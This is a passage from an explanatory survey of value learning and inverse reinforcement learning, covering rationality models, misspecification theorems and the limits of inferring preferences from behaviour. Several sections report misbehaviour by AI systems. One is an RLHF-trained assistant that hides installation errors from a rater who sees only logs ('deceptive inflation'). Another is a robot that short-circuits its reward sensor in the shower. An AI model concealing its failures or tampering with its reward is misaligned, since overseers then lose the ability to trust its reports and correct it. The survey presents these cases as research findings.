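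The match between 54 per cent and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The share of people who draw a conclusion is also a different quantity from one learner's confidence in it. And because the walker was fictional, neither answer could be checked against a true preference. Still, the experiments show that many people don't simply count choices when they judge what someone wants. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

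### What the person did not know

A person's choices depend on what she believes and what she wants, and the learner observes neither. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner assumes she knew this, it has to find another reason for the trip, perhaps that she enjoys the walk. Similarly, someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects.

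The learner can treat beliefs as unknown and infer them together with preferences, as Evans and colleagues did. In one version of their example, a noodle shop along the longer route is closed, but the walker may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought it was open. If she was sure the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way. Allowing for false beliefs prevents a confident mistake, but it leaves the learner with more possible explanations for the same walk.

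Adding beliefs to a model of a rational person doesn't account for forgetting, because the modelled person starts with some beliefs and updates them rationally as she sees more. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that infers someone's goals from her key presses. If she keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, the learner may infer that she wants to reset it. This behaviour would be hard to explain by modelling her as rational with limited information, since people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

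People may also be unsure of their own tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries many genres before she finds that she likes thrillers most. Suppose a system inferring her tastes assumes only that her average loss from not watching her favourite genre shrinks towards zero. The system can then do well at finding her favourite by copying her latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other genres. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices provide no further evidence about comedies or westerns.

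The result is better for a viewer who keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while her estimates of her own enjoyment converge on the truth. If the learner knows the noise parameter β and the sum of the rewards, it can then infer each genre's value from how often she picks it. Her early mistakes do limited damage to the inference because they fade as her estimates improve, whereas a habit or a persistent false belief may never fade.

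### Raters who see only part of the work

False beliefs matter more when people rate an AI's work, because training can then reward the AI for causing them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on human comparisons. In the paper's example, an assistant installs graphics software while the rater reads only a log of what happened. The assistant can hide errors from the rater by adding an instruction that discards error messages.

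Suppose a rater judges an assistant's work from a log, and she values an untouched system at 0 and a failed installation at −5. If the log shows an error, she values the outcome at −5. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that it hides a failure, she values the outcome at −0.5. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so when an empty log does hide a failure, it takes −0.5 as her value for that failure, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

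Lang and colleagues assume that the rater follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to the total reward she expects given what she saw. RLHF then produces a policy that looks as good to her as possible. They proved a theorem about cases in which the policy that looks best is not in fact optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best, provided that each state always produces the same observation. Compared with the optimal policy, the one that looks best must do at least one of two things:

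- *Deceptive inflation*: it looks better to the rater and increases how much she overestimates its results.
- *Overjustification*: it gives up real value and reduces how much she underestimates its results.

An assistant engages in deceptive inflation when it hides its errors. It overjustifies when it fills the log with detail the rater doesn't want so that she won't suspect it of skipping the job.

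Giving the learner the rater's beliefs helps in some cases but not all. Lang and colleagues tested four variants of their software examples with simulated raters. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy. A version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three variants, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining variant, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. The rater's comparisons therefore could not show how she valued each of these two outcomes separately, and reward functions that favour suppressing errors still fitted her choices.

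Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states is also unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about a smaller set of features instead, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching a video of a simulated hand in front of a ball sometimes thought the hand had grasped it. A learner with a model of this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they liked. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity about what a rater values disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. They propose using large pretrained models to estimate raters' beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested the proposal.

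### Ninety-nine dull days

Someone with accurate beliefs and steady preferences can still mislead a learner if her plan is long. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her actions correctly. A learner that models her plan perfectly predicts all of them, but one that identifies her goal and mispredicts two days scores lower than the learner that has her values wrong.

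Bayesian IRL tolerates more error than this, because it scores probabilities rather than correct guesses. If the first learner gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, the probability it assigns to the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A learner with the right goal does better if it gives her actual behaviour a probability of at least about 0.946 each day, so it needs only a fairly rough understanding of her plan. The margin narrows as plans get longer. With 999 dull days before the goal, and a first learner that gives the boring task a probability of 0.999, the learner with the right goal needs a daily probability of about 0.992.

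Suppose a person does a boring task only to reach a goal, and a learner wrongly infers that she values the task itself. The mistake shows when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the learner will predict that she carries on with the task, and an assistant built on it might keep finding her more of the same work.

One could object that a person's behaviour reveals her goal in many small ways. For example, someone studying for an exam concentrates on what the exam will cover, which would be odd if she were studying for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think the objection is reasonable, but they point to a discouraging precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, and researchers expected models built on trees to predict words better than models that treat a sentence as a sequence. The sequence models predicted better, perhaps because the tree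 structure affects predictions only in uncommon cases. Plans may likewise have little effect on most predictions of behaviour. Giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100, might help, but the designer would need some idea of which predictions those are.

### Means taken for ends

When a person does a dull task as a means to something else, a learner can mistake the task for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad this mistake can be. Its first example is a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she hates vegetables and eats them for her health.

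IRL can in principle handle this, because Q includes later rewards, as in the stairs and kettle example. Learning from comparisons often can't, because the learner usually adds up only the rewards within each short clip, whereas the person judging the clips may also consider what they lead to. Suppose two clips begin in the same state and end one step later in different states. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the person chooses according to the *value* of the final states, meaning the reward expected from there on, relative to the long-run average. The learner treats this difference in value as a difference in immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering enough pairs to link all the states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

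Programmers often reward progress towards a goal to speed up training, but this can fail. In the paper's canonical example, an agent has three possible states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | Effect of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Returns to the common state |

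If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends most of its time in the common state and earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1, always moving would earn about 1.03 per step under that function, but staying at the instrumental goal would earn 5. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

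Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it equals

(1 − b) × reward + b × value

for some b greater than 0 and at most 1. They call b the degree of conflation. Their theorem assumes that b never falls below some fixed positive minimum, however small, as M and ε vary. For large enough M and small enough ε, any policy that maximises the learned reward then earns a true average of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a b of just over 0.02 is enough. The value of the instrumental goal is almost as high as that of the terminal goal, and the agent can enjoy it at every step.

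The theorem applies only to this example, with policies compared by their average reward over unlimited time. Marklund and colleagues think real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect similar failures in environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but valuable states are easy to revisit. They point to an agent trained with learned rewards on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had to use a ladder to reach a key. Reaching the key would have ended the game, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

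Some mistakes of this type are less harmful in theory. If raters judge how much worse an action is than the best one available, and the learner treats this shortfall as a negative reward, the optimal policy stays the same. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned reward was only approximate.

### The case for the noise model

Boltzmann rationality remains the usual assumption partly because it is easy to work with. It adds only one parameter, β, and with two options, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, had to search over combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, even for a small grid with a few restaurants.

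Random noise in choices can also be informative. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, whether she likes it slightly more or a hundred times more. A Boltzmann-rational person takes tea more often the more she prefers it, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

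The assumption is also roughly right for some narrow tasks. Steinhardt and Evans mention people choosing their favourite photos from a display. These people can see everything that matters and don't need to plan far ahead, so most of the errors described above are unlikely.

The Boltzmann noise model has sometimes performed worse than richer models when researchers compared them on human behaviour. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob and colleagues (2024) assume that people plan well but stop early, and infer how much planning each person does. Their model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring goals from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred planning budgets also correlated with the chess players' skill.

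Designers who model human error as a specific bias instead of random noise can choose the wrong bias. Many psychologists study learning by having people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. They often fit models in which people revise their estimates at constant rates, and conclude that people learn more from good news than from bad. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that an unbiased Bayesian learner can appear to have this bias, because its revisions get smaller as evidence accumulates and a constant rate cannot capture this. The paper compares both kinds of model on human choices from an earlier experiment and proposes new experiments to tell them apart. A value learner whose model of people includes this bias would correct for an error that people may not be making.

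A bias may also vary within one person. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within individuals. A hyperbolic model with one discount parameter, k, per person would account for some of that variation incorrectly. There is also no agreed list of biases to choose from. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that there are many ways to build toy agents with preferences and biases, none of which seems universal, because "bias" covers quite different kinds of mathematical objects.

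Another option is to change how people choose instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found in experiments that teaching people a particular model of preference made their choices fit it more closely (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). This could help with paid raters, whom a company can train, but not with records of everyday behaviour.

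A model can also predict people's choices better without inferring their values better. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they could not have checked their results on real ones. They would have needed each person's true reward function, which they could have learned only from her behaviour or reports, by assuming how these relate to what she values.

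## How much error in the rationality model can be tolerated

No model of how people choose will be exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward function. If the distortion is also small, better psychology will steadily improve value learning. If a tiny error can make the inferred reward function badly wrong, a better model may be no safer than a crude one. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

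### A definition of robustness

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a rationality model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's behaviour comes from another function, g. If her true reward function is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R_H that gives the same policy under its own model, so that f(R_H) = g(R\*). The model is misspecified if f and g differ. The paper assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows her policy exactly.

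R_H rarely has to match R\* in every detail. Skalse and Abate therefore sort reward functions into classes and accept R_H if it is in the same class as R\*. For a given way of sorting, P, they call f *P-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are in the same class. A learner that applies f to behaviour from g then always ends up with an acceptable reward function.
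- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are in the same class. The learner would then also succeed if its model were right.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are different functions, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

One way to sort reward functions puts them in the same class if they have the same optimal policies. A stricter way requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a woman values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, and a learner concludes that she likes tea best and coffee least. The learner passes the looser test because it correctly identifies tea as her favourite, but it fails the stricter one because it would bring her water instead of coffee if the tea ran out.

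### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate proved that, by the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, provided that in every state the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes her best action more often than any other. The woman could take tea 50 per cent of the time, water 30 per cent and coffee 20 per cent, and the learner would still identify tea as her favourite. But the guarantee does not cover the tea lover from the previous section, who takes coffee on 73 days out of 100 because the machine is next to her desk.

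By the stricter standard, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β. In this example, the learner would rank water above coffee because the person takes water more often.

Both of the other common models are less robust. The model of an optimal person tolerates no misspecification by either standard. The causal entropy model adds a bonus for acting randomly, and by the stricter standard it tolerates only an error in the size of that bonus. Skalse and Abate rank it between the other two in overall robustness.

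### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or transition function, even by the looser standard, because γ and the transition function determine which changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour.

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because whatever a person gains on arriving in a state she loses, after discounting, on the next step. The gain and loss cancel only if γ equals her discount factor.

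Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor γ of 0.91, but the woman's real discount factor is 0.90. The learner can't rule out a reward function that adds 910 for every step that ends in the kitchen and −1,000 for every step that begins there. With γ at 0.91, the −1,000 arrives one step later and counts as −910, so the two cancel. With γ at 0.90, it counts as −900, which leaves a net reward of 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen. If a cup of tea is worth 1 to her, an assistant that uses this reward function with the correct discount factor will try to keep her in the kitchen. A smaller error in γ would have the same effect if the added rewards were larger.

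Errors in the transition function can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on an action's outcome, but behaviour reveals only the average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a learner believes that a kettle fails 10 per cent of the time. Valuing success at 1 and failure at 0 gives an average of 0.9, but so does valuing success at −99 and failure at 900. If the kettle really fails 8 per cent of the time, the second pair of values gives an average of about −19, which makes switching it on look very bad.

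*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. The 2024 paper replaces the classes of reward functions used in the earlier work with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means that they are largely unrelated. Worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

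A model is ε-robust if it meets the same four conditions with "in the same class" replaced by "at most ε apart". Skalse and Abate proved that, for any ε below 0.5, none of the standard models is ε-robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small. The only exception for the discount factor is a world in which actions don't affect what happens next.

They also proved that a tiny change in the observed policy can lead the learner to reverse the ranking. This holds for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, a woman who values tea at 0.001 more than coffee chooses tea 50.025 per cent of the time, and a woman with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975 per cent of the time. A bias that shifted her choices by 0.05 percentage points could therefore make one preference look like the other.

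The distance doesn't depend on the overall size of rewards, so a reversed preference counts as the worst possible error even when the preference is trivial. If it is trivial, confusing these two women would do them almost no harm. But the learner can't determine from their choices whether it is trivial, because a woman who values tea at 1 more than coffee and chooses very erratically, with a β of 0.001, would produce the same percentages.

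A fairer objection is that these are worst-case results. A model fails the test if the learner could confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if the learner would do well with most others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

Even an exactly correct rationality model may not be enough to learn a person's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied hyperbolic discounters and others whose preferences can reverse as time passes. In their example, a person buys a gym membership planning to exercise, but once she has it she prefers to go home.

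It isn't obvious which of these choices her best policy should follow, and there are several ways to model someone in her position. Skalse and Abate define three new behavioural models for people who discount like this. They prove that, even with unlimited data and the right model, these people's behaviour does not generally reveal enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

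### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, although they too began with a negative result. Their learner describes the reward with parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in θ by its squared distance from the true value, and the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

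Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any record of actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The learner's estimate of that person's reward still has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest at θ. Suppose her θ is close to 0, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval around 0.9. If the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, the learner will infer a high θ. But the interval has to be extremely narrow for her behaviour to stay close to the model. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, she would pick a number inside it less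 than once in a thousand tries. Hong and colleagues therefore think such cases are unlikely in practice.

Their positive result relies on two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is that the person's policy and the model's are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, the probability of an action can rise to a peak and then fall, but it cannot fall and later recover, and the peak must not be too flat. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate even better should never lead her to switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

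average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c is a positive constant that is larger for sharper peaks. The average on the left is over the records the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the states she visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the largest error that the bound allows.

Hong and colleagues also showed that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities. For a person with discount factor γ\* and a model that assumes γ, the limit is

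2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

This bound can be too loose to be very useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is about 4.4. The divergence between a person who takes tea 99 per cent of the time and a model that predicts she will take it 1 per cent of the time is only slightly higher, at 4.5.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the formula, because the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence in both settings they tested. The first setting was three small grids, where a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth θ, which the learner had to infer. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too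 heavily. The second setting was *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and θ was the pad's position. Here the simulated players misjudged the effect of engine power or had not finished learning to play.

They then collected games from 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained one policy to imitate all ten, and gave the learner models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more weight a model gave to the human policy, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

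The researchers set the goal in this test, so they could check the learner's answer. But the learner had only one number to infer, and each change to the model moved the model directly towards the policy that represented the players. Someone refining a model of everyday behaviour doesn't know which changes will bring it closer to how people act.

### Which assumptions real people meet

Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, while Hong and colleagues proved that the damage is at most proportional to the error. Both results can be true because they concern different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues' bound requires a single best fit, and there is none if the learner considers both a reward function and a version of it altered by potential shaping, because the two fit the data equally well. Hong and colleagues also cap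 the size of rewards, which limits how large the numbers in the kitchen example can get.

Skalse and Abate object that a unique best fit is unrealistic in most applications. They add that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues accept that uniqueness is a strong assumption, but regard ambiguity about the reward as a separate problem from errors in the human model.

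A unique best fit is plausible when only one or two numbers are unknown, such as the position of a landing pad. Designers of narrow value learners can often limit the unknowns in this way. An ambitious learner would need a set of reward functions wide enough to cover most of what people care about, and its designers would find it much harder to exclude every misleading function without also excluding the true one.

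Whether log-concavity holds depends on how the person deals with her own preferences. It fails for the sophisticated walker from the previous section, who takes a longer route to a cafe so that a doughnut shop won't tempt her. She takes the short route past the shop if she doesn't care about doughnuts, the long route if she likes them a little, and the short route again if she likes them so much that she would choose one on reflection. As her liking for doughnuts grows, the probability of the short route falls and then rises, which violates log-concavity. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity also fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

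The Boltzmann guarantee from 2023 requires only that people choose their best action more often than any other. This is a reasonable assumption for practised tasks with quick feedback, such as parking a car. It is much less plausible for decisions that involve habit, temptation or false beliefs, which include many of those that ambitious value learning would most need to interpret. The optimistic results therefore give some support to narrow value learning but very little to ambitious value learning.

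### People who act in order to teach

A designer who can't tell which model is right can still ask which mistake would do less harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks this about people who may or may not be trying to teach a robot. A *literal* person pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

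In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, and if it assumes she is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to zero. Wrongly assuming she is pedagogic therefore makes the robot rule out the grass on too little evidence, while wrongly assuming she is literal only makes it learn less than it could have.

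Milli and Dragan proved that the same asymmetry holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs rank as follows:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

Each robot is by definition the best partner for the kind of person it assumes. A person who teaches therefore does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with a literal robot, and a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching. The proof also assumes that a person who teaches a literal robot does no worse than if she had behaved literally, which completes the ranking of the four pairs.

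To test this on people, Milli and Dragan used data from 60 participants in one of Ho and colleagues' experiments. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who they believed would see their path and then cross a different grid.

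As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot paired with literal participants was less accurate than a literal robot paired with participants who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when participants were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone who tries to teach behaves like the model of a teacher. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. A mixed model predicted their behaviour much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

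Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about preferences. Recast in terms of drinks, the example has three tea drinkers, two of whom take tea and one water, and six coffee drinkers, four of whom take coffee and two water. Two models agree about tea drinkers, but one correctly puts a coffee drinker's chance of taking water at a third, while the other puts it at two thirds. The accurate model makes these choices four times as probable as the inaccurate one does. But if a learner starts with even odds that each person prefers tea or coffee, the accurate model gives each of the three people who took water a 50 per cent chance of being a coffee drinker. The inaccurate model gives 67 per cent, which is closer to the true share of two in three, because its error happens to offset the learner's mistaken prior.

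Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape by adding to a stack of two blocks. The person adds one block, then the robot adds one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Someone who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape can put it at the side or on top. If a literal robot starts with probability b that she wants the wide shape, seeing a block at the side raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. With b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If b is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall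 shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a clear sign that she wants the wide one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling costs nothing. Their proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and they did not test the method with human participants. Applying Milli and Dragan's four pairs to the block example with b = 0.25 shows how much depends on whether people teach:

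| | Wrong shape with a literal robot | Wrong shape with a pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 25% | 37.5% |
| Pedagogic person | 25% | 0% |

The literal robot fails whenever the person wants the wide shape. The pedagogic robot fails when a literal person wants the tall shape and happens to put her block at the side. The pedagogic robot therefore does better overall if more than a third of people teach.

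Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. In the block example, someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can learn to put her block on top next time. With a literal robot, someone who wants the wide shape can't get it by acting differently unless the robot's prior changes.

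## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The errors described so far arose because the learner knew too little about a person or had the wrong model of how she chooses. But even a learner that could predict everything she would ever do would still need an assumption about which of her actions are mistakes, and observing her further could not provide one.

### The easy goal inference problem

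In a post in the *Value Learning* sequence, alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty by removing the others. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and access to a person's complete policy, a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The learner's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and thinks it remains wide open, even for a simplified human making simple decisions in a toy universe.

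The table lets the learner predict her perfectly, but Christiano argues that prediction is the wrong target. Engineers usually assume that a more accurate model is better, which is fine if they want a machine to match an expert at a task. However, part of the promise of AI is making better decisions than any available expert, and a perfect model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A system that improves on her choices has to depart from her policy somewhere, and it needs a model of her mistakes to determine where.

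Suppose a woman prefers tea but has a coffee machine next to her desk, and she always drinks coffee at her desk and tea in the kitchen. An assistant that imitates her choices will bring her coffee at her desk and tea in the kitchen. If it treats the coffee as a mistake, it will bring her tea in both places, and if it treats the tea as a mistake, it will bring her coffee in both. All three assistants could be working from the same record of her choices, which is why Christiano calls the error model, the account of which choices are mistakes, "the main affair".

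He doubts that anyone can write this model down. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, so a principled answer to what the brain optimises would probably be reproductive success, which is not what value learners are looking for. Cognitive science might produce a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. A simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

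### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's policy π rules out no reward function. They call the rationality model a *planner*, p. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's biases and skill. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

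Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The woman might love tea, hate it, or care only about the number of pigeons outside her window, and in each case there is a planner that makes her drink exactly what she drinks now.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

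| Planner and reward | What this implies about the woman | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, which always returns π; reward of 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and would act the same whatever she wanted | Anything, since all outcomes are worth 0 |
| Greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward; reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She wants coffee at her desk and tea in the kitchen | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
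| Anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward; reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She always takes the drink she likes less | Bring tea to her desk and coffee to the kitchen |

Her policy fits these three explanations as well as it fits the sensible one, that she prefers tea and has a bad habit at her desk.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. If a person always acts optimally, a learner can remove the harmful part of that ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments. If she may be irrational, this does not work in general, because a planner that is indifferent to reward can reproduce her behaviour in every environment.

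The same problem appears in the Bayesian calculation. Suppose the learner allows for people with β = −1, who tend to choose the option they like less, as well as people with β = 1, who tend to choose the option they prefer. A coffee drinker with β = −1 takes tea 73 per cent of the time, just like a tea drinker with β = 1. If the learner considers both values of β equally likely, its probability that a person prefers tea stays at 0.5 however many cups of tea she takes. If the learner is initially 90 per cent sure that β is 1, three cups of tea raise the probability to 0.86, but no number of cups can raise it above 0.9, the learner's initial confidence that she tends to choose what she prefers.

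Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to the philosopher David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In this comparison, a person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function corresponds to what ought to be.

### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function could still try to act cautiously, but Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how much caution can help in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading comes from the shower or from baking cakes.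 Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to value learning by treating a person's policy as a corrupted version of the policy that would be best for her.

For any policy π that the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of π if the true reward function is R. In words, the assistant's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy it could have followed.

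The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is 1 − R if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy under one is the worst under the other. The proof then takes the R with the largest gap, G, between the total rewards of the best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy earns x less than the best policy under R, it earns G − x less than the best policy under the mirror image. These two shortfalls, called regrets, add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

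Suppose an assistant has to bring the woman either tea or coffee every day, and one of them is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If it always brings tea, it could lose 1 a day, the most possible. If it tosses a coin, it loses an average of ½ a day whichever she prefers. No policy guarantees a smaller average loss, but tossing a coin makes no use of her past behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues don't consider their theorem surprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. All their positive results assume some limit on corruption, for example that the designers have made sure the sensor works in certain places.

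### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, fails to separate values from mistakes. Theorems of this kind often matter little in practice, because a learner with that preference can avoid the problem they describe. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but scientists still have good reason to choose a smooth one.

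They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R) needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R and output the policy π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair.
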